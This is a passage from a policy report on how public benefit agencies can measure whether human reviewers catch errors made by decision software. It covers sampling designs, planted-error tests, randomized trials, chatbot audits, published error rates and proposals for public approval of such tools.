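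Auditors can save work with stratified sampling, which means sampling some groups of cases more heavily than others and weighting the results to match the whole caseload. For example, suppose officials who perform like Reviewer A handle 100,000 outputs, of which 5,000 are wrong. They change 3,900 outputs, correcting 2,000 errors, and miss the other 3,000 errors among the 96,100 outputs they leave alone. Every agency knows which outputs its officials changed, so it can sample the two groups separately. It may also know from experience that errors are more common in some files, such as those with several employers. The table is based on the assumption that a fifth of the files contain four fifths of the errors.

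| How the auditors choose cases | Cases to re-decide for a margin of 7 points |
|---|---|
| At random from all outputs | 4,000 |
| Changed and unchanged outputs separately | about 2,060 |
| The same, with unchanged outputs split by risk of error | about 1,350 |

The last design samples about 250 changed outputs, 520 unchanged ones from the riskier files and 580 from the rest. It saves two thirds of the work, but the auditors would expect to find only four or five errors in the last group. Each would represent about 135 errors in the full caseload, so one mistaken verdict by the panel could noticeably shift the result.

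The same caution applies to cases the software never flagged. If auditors re-decide 300 of them and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. That would be 10,000 errors among a million unflagged claims.

The usual objection to such audits is their cost. Chohlas-Wood assumes a rate of $40 an hour for an experienced American reviewer. At that rate and 45 minutes a case, re-deciding 1,350 cases would cost about $40,000 and re-deciding 4,000 about $120,000, plus the panel's time. A state or national agency can afford that, but a small county might have to share auditors with its neighbours or rely on planted errors.

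### Planting known errors

A seeded error test needs cases whose right answer is known. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, and the protocol transfers well to benefit offices. The testers establish the answer independently, keep a verified copy, introduce one known fault, and require whoever finds it to point to the evidence. They also record what information was available and how long the check took.

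A benefit agency could test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some in draft decisions. For example, it could take a closed claim that a panel has already decided, produce a draft that leaves out the doctor's letter, and give it to reviewers among ordinary drafts. Reviewers should have to name the fault, because one who rejects the draft over a misspelt address has not caught the planted error. The agency should use closed or invented cases, because a real person could lose a payment if a reviewer missed an error planted in a live claim.

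The test also needs correct outputs, because an official who rejects everything would get a perfect score if every output were wrong. The French data protection regulator warns that human intervention can worsen results because some people accept whatever the system suggests and others reject it on principle (CNIL, 2024). If officials override about 2 per cent of correct outputs, measuring this false override rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 750 correct outputs.

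*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares neutral instructions with instructions to look for errors. An agency could give half its reviewers the usual instructions and tell the other half that some drafts contain an error. If only the second group finds the missing letter, reviewers can recognise the problem but do not normally look for it, perhaps because they have too little time. If neither group finds it, the screen may not show the letter, or reviewers may not know why it matters.

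A seeded test measures how well officials catch the errors its designers thought to include. Suppose officials catch 80 per cent of misread figures and 10 per cent of omitted documents. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 45 per cent. If nine in ten of the software's actual errors are omitted documents and the rest are misread figures, officials catch 17 per cent of errors in real cases. The agency can correct for this by weighting the test results to match the mix of errors that blind re-decision finds, so the two methods work best together.

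Officials may also be more careful during a test, or learn to recognise the planted cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong. That seems sensible, but the agency should keep those cases out of the test, or the results will reflect whether officials remember them. It should also spread the test across many officials. If ten officials each see 20 of the 200 planted errors, and a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between officials, the margin of error grows from 7 points to nearly 12.

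### Software alone, official alone, and both together

To learn whether another arrangement would work better, an agency needs more than a catch rate. It needs to compare the error rates of the software alone, officials working without the software, and officials reviewing the software's outputs. The Colorado trial compared all three for drafting questions. To test decisions, the agency would randomly assign closed cases to officials with or without the software's output, run the software on every case, and have a panel judge the results without knowing how each was produced.

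A trial without a software-only arm can support a misleading claim. If officials alone get 12 per cent of cases wrong, software alone 5 per cent, and the two together 4.9 per cent, the agency can truthfully announce that software has more than halved its officials' errors, even though human review lowered the software's error rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

When the right decision depends on a future event, closed cases lack some of the outcomes needed to check it. As described earlier, nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael 2024) shows that random assignment gets around much of this problem. Suppose that a judge decides 1,000 cases with a risk score and 1,000 without, and releases 700 defendants in each group. With the score, 70 of those released miss court, and without it 90 do. Random assignment makes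 the groups alike, so about the same number in each would have missed court if the judge had released everyone. That number is unknown, but it cancels out when the groups are compared. With the score, the judge must have detained about 20 more people who would have missed court and about 20 fewer who would have appeared.

The method is less informative about replacing the judge, because the software would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody observed what those people would have done if released. Even so, Ben-Michael found that replacing the judge in the study with an algorithm, whether a risk score or a large language model, made the decisions worse.

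### Appeals as a warning

An audit can use appeal results without paying for new reviews, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. One in ten of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, as do one in fifty of the others. The tribunal reverses 90 of the 100 wrong refusals it hears and, by mistake, 9 of the 180 correct ones. It therefore reverses 35 per cent of the refusals it hears, although only 10 per cent of all refusals were wrong.

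The reversal rate can also change while the agency's decisions stay the same. If a new advice centre helps twice as many wrongly refused people to appeal, the rate rises to about 50 per cent. If the agency makes the appeal form so difficult that most people give up, the number of reversals falls.

Reversals are more useful for identifying types of error than for counting errors. For each reversal, the agency can record whether the fault lay in the data, the rule, the prediction or a missing fact, and whether the reviewing official had the evidence. Ten reversals in a month involving the same misread form justify an immediate search for other claimants with that form. Reversals will never reveal wrong approvals, which is another reason to sample approvals at random.

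### Watching a system after launch

A system that passes its tests can later get worse. Ho and colleagues list changes in data, law, software and users' needs among the reasons, and recommend continuous checks over a single test. Problems often appear first in the inputs, so an agency can track how many documents the scanner fails to read, how many fields are blank and how old the records in a linked database are. Such tracking would have shown the age of South Africa's unemployment data before the agency used it to refuse anyone.

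Changes in error rates take longer to detect. If auditors re-decide 200 cases a month and the software's error rate rises from 5 to 7 per cent, they can expect to find 14 errors a month instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over six months, they can expect 84 instead of 60, which chance would rarely produce. A manager who looks only at the latest month may miss a real increase for a long time. But a manager who checks 20 indicators every month, and treats any result that chance would produce only 1 time in 20 as an alarm, will get about one false alarm a month.

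Measuring differences between groups requires still larger samples. Green wants agencies to track overrides for racial disparities, which they can do from existing records if they record race. But a difference in override rates may mean that officials treat one group unfairly, or that the software makes more mistakes about that group and officials are correcting them. The agency needs error and catch rates for each group to tell which. In a random sample of 4,000 cases, a minority that makes up a tenth of claimants will account for about 400 cases and 20 wrong outputs, so the margin of error is again 21 points. The auditors have to sample that group more heavily or combine several years of data.

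### An audit that needed nobody's permission

In July 2025, Ho and colleagues audited state chatbots that answer questions about unemployment insurance. No official was reviewing the chatbots' answers, so the audit did not measure how often reviewers catch errors. But it used the principle of a seeded test, asking questions whose answers the tester already knows, and it shows that a basic test can cost little.

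The researchers searched the web, found chatbots in 25 states, and asked each one three questions. Fourteen gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to provide, and six on whether someone who resigned because of health problems could qualify. Georgia had claimed that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99 per cent of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents. New York's chatbot, which had won an award, answered none of the three questions.

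Five states appeared to use generative AI, and their chatbots did better. On a longer test of 11 questions, Indiana's and Mississippi's each got ten right, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three. Some of the mistakes would be hard for a claimant to spot. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that total earnings must be at least one and a half times earnings in the best quarter. It then concluded that $7,000 was too little for someone who earned $3,000 in their best quarter, although the rule requires only $4,500. Ho and colleagues doubt that satisfaction surveys or casual use would expose such errors.

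The audit asked too few questions to rank the states reliably, and such results go out of date quickly. The researchers found Nevada's chatbot in a first round in August 2024, but it was gone by the second. The audit shows that outsiders can check an agency's claims when they can use the system themselves. Nobody outside an agency can use a caseworker's screen, so lawmakers would have to give auditors access.

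### Audits that check the paperwork

Many existing audits look mainly at procedures. *A Guide to AI Audits*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes checking that suitable policies exist, that staff follow them and that controls are adequate. The ICO's template for reporting on these audits describes a desk review of policies, interviews with staff and a review of documents. These methods can reveal that nobody trained the reviewers. But an agency with excellent documents could still pass even if its officials miss most errors, unless the auditors interpret "adequate" to include a test of performance.

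According to Ho and colleagues, California departments must evaluate large IT contracts after completion, but they do so on a form with yes-or-no questions about whether the work was on time, within budget and up to the contract's standards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that cost more. A checklist is still useful if it includes a question on the catch rate, the margin of error and the name of whoever measured it.

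EDPS (2026), a checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor, calls for oversight that is documented and proportionate to the risk. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, it also covers performance indicators, appeal mechanisms, analysis of causes after a failure, and authority for operators to suspend the system. However, an agency could choose the override rate as its performance indicator and learn very little about whether review corrects errors.

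The auditor should have no stake in the result, unlike the Board of Veterans' Appeals when it measured its own accuracy. A national audit office or an inspector general could draw the sample, hold the planted cases and publish the findings. It could borrow experienced caseworkers from other regions to decide the cases. Drawing the sample after decisions are final prevents the agency from taking special care with cases it knows will be checked. The auditors should also examine agreements as closely as disagreements, unlike the states that gave extra scrutiny only to food-benefit cases marked as errors.

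The published report should give the software's error rate, the catch rate and the false override rate, each with its margin of error, and break them down by type of error and by group where there are enough cases. Readers also need to know how the auditors chose the cases, what they counted as an error and whether that definition has changed. The agency can reasonably keep the planted cases and its fraud criteria secret, but it has no comparable reason to withhold the rates.

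The IRS, the US tax agency, has published something similar for its telephone advice. It records calls, has staff review a random sample, and reported for 2023 that 91.4 per cent of answers on tax law and 89.2 per cent of those about accounts were accurate. Ho and colleagues trace the system to a 1998 law that made the fair treatment of taxpayers a standard for judging employees. They found no equivalent requirement for unemployment call centres. Courts can also order measurement. A Missouri judge, for example, ordered the state's food-benefit agency to report its telephone waiting times and how many applicants it refused for missing an interview.

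### What should follow from a bad result

A low catch rate can have several causes that call for different remedies. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can recognise them and whether the available interventions work. If no reviewer finds an omitted letter even when told to look for a fault, the agency should change the screen or the software. If only some officials find it, training may help, or the agency could send such cases to the officials who are good at them. If officials notice errors but approve the outputs anyway, the agency should look at its speed targets and at how much work an override takes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking for a written reason whether officials agree or disagree, which would at least make the two choices equally laborious.

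People already affected by errors should not have to wait for a remedy. In the stratified audit above, the auditors would find about 69 missed errors among the 520 riskier files they re-decided. The agency should correct those 69, but they are only 3 per cent of the roughly 2,400 missed errors in that group. It also has to identify what the 69 have in common and search all its past decisions for the same pattern. It can do this only if it kept the inputs, the output, the software version and a record of what the official saw. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that limited traceability makes errors harder to identify and correct.

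Agencies should decide before the audit what result will make them suspend the software, because once they have the results they can find a reason to keep using it. The threshold can vary by type of decision, so an agency could stop using drafts that refuse or reclaim money but keep using those that approve a payment. A full suspension can also harm people if there are too few staff to take over, as there were in Minnesota during the pandemic, so the agency has to plan who will decide the cases instead.

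### Simulating review before paying for it

An agency that has not yet bought a system has no decisions to audit, but it can use a simulation to estimate the effect of review. Chohlas-Wood simulated how American states could bring their food-benefit payment error rates below 6 per cent, the threshold at which the new federal charges begin, if an experienced reviewer checked some cases before the first payment.

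The simulation compares three ways of directing that reviewer. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and the reviewer searches the riskiest ones. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. In the third, the reviewer checks the flags in an order set by the risk scores, then searches cases without flags.

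Chohlas-Wood used errors that state auditors had recorded in 2024 and assumed how well software and reviewers would catch them, without having a language model read any files. He assumed that the software could detect errors visible in the documents, but not, for example, a job the applicant never mentioned. It would flag 80 per cent of the detectable errors, and 80 per cent of its flags would be right. A reviewer would spend five minutes on each flag and fix 80 per cent of the real errors it identified, so the chance of fixing a detectable error is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Without a flag, the reviewer would spend ten minutes on each part of the case, such as earned income, and have a 50 per cent chance of fixing all the errors in it.

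Of the 48 mainland states and the District of Columbia, 27 started at or above the threshold. The table shows how many each method brought below it, under the main assumptions and some alternatives.

| Assumptions | Risk scores only | AI flags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 25 | 19 | 26 |
| Software can detect fewer kinds of error | 25 | 14 | 25 |
| Reviewers fix 60% of flagged errors | 25 | 17 | 24 |
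| Reviewers fix all flagged errors | 25 | 21 | 27 |
| Searches without a flag succeed 80% of the time | 27 | 19 | 27 |

In the 25 places where both methods reached the target, using risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as combining them with flags. But much of that advantage comes from assuming that a flag halves the time and makes success more likely. If searches without a flag succeed 80 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 2.8. The combined method still took less time in most places under every alternative assumption that Chohlas-Wood tried, so the finding that it saves time is more credible than the estimate of how much.

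The simulation cannot show that a language model would find these errors or that officials would respond to the flags as assumed. It also counts only the five minutes wasted on a false flag, but a reviewer might believe the flag and change a correct payment to a wrong one, just as the caseworkers in Los Angeles abandoned correct answers. If 20 of 100 flags are false and a reviewer accepts half of those, the review would fix 64 of the 80 real errors and introduce ten new ones. The simulation also leaves out wrongful refusals, delays and new demands for documents.

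Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that performance may differ in practice and recommends first comparing the flags with human assessments, then running pilots to measure how accurately and quickly reviewers resolve them. The simulation is most useful for deciding what those pilots should measure. For instance, it indicates that the combined method performs worse when reviewers fail to fix flagged errors than when the software misses some, because nobody searches a flagged case any further.

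### Evidence first, then public approval

Green would require this kind of evidence for any use of the software. He proposes replacing the general requirement for human oversight with a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the tool. Green would forbid some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency has to consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, given the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the software has passed rigorous and open tests, the agency can rely mostly on the software, and Green accepts that too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless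 research shows that the tool helps them.

Green would presume that an official's review of automated outputs is ineffective until the agency shows that it works. He suggests testing the review first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. The agency could go ahead only if both the decisions and the oversight looked satisfactory, and it would need a plan for monitoring them afterwards.

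In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the tool. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's consent before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which the agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments and must respond to them.

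Public approval would help most with errors that no reviewer of individual cases can correct. If Michigan had published its wage-averaging method in advance, an employment lawyer could have objected before the first fraud finding. The UK Home Office's abandoned visa tool used nationality as a risk factor, which led to accusations of "entrenched racism", according to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. An official reading one application could not have settled whether using nationality was acceptable, but a legislature could at least have debated it.

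The proposal does less to guarantee accuracy. A council can approve a bad tool after a persuasive presentation, and laboratory tests leave out the habits that officials develop over years. Ho and colleagues add that requiring tests only for new software favours the existing process, which is untested and may be worse. They would let agencies run small pilots with safeguards, measure human performance alongside the software's, and match the rigour of the test to the risk. These changes seem necessary, since a year's delay also harms people whom an overloaded office is wrongly refusing. To keep the burden of proof on the agency, the approval could expire after two years unless the agency publishes satisfactory results from real cases.

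### Better reviewers or fewer reviews

Green also considers the more modest alternative of improving individual review. He mentions asking officials for a preliminary decision before they see the output, training them, and replacing recommendations with tools that support their own reasoning. But he expects limited gains, because judging a prediction can be harder than making one. He also argues that even perfect reviewers would make an unjust system easier to defend. Even if he is right on both points, displaying a payslip beside the figure that the software read from it will help some claimants this year, whatever the legislature decides about the system.

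An agency could instead rely mainly on audits and review far fewer individual cases. Concentrating review on riskier files could correct more errors and introduce fewer in the same time. Giving each of 100,000 outputs a ten-minute check takes nearly 17,000 hours. Officials who perform like Reviewer A would correct 2,000 errors in that time and introduce 1,900. If they spent the same hours on only the riskier fifth of the files, they could give each one 50 minutes. If the extra time raised the catch rate there to 60 per cent and left the false override rate at 2 per cent, they would correct 2,400 errors and introduce 320.

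Under this arrangement, nobody would review the other 80,000 cases before the decisions took effect, and about 1,000 of those decisions would be wrong. A random audit would estimate that number and might reveal a pattern, but it would correct only the errors in its sample and any others that fit the pattern. The arrangement also depends on the agency being able to tell which files are risky, and it may be unlawful where a statute requires a person to decide every case.

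The best balance between individual review and random audits probably depends on the consequences of a mistake. For a refusal or a demand for repayment, a proper individual review is worth doing even if audits show that it catches only half the errors, as long as it introduces few new ones. For routine approvals, where a mistake costs the treasury a modest sum, random audits could replace most individual sign-offs. The EDPS likewise allows lighter oversight for lower risks.
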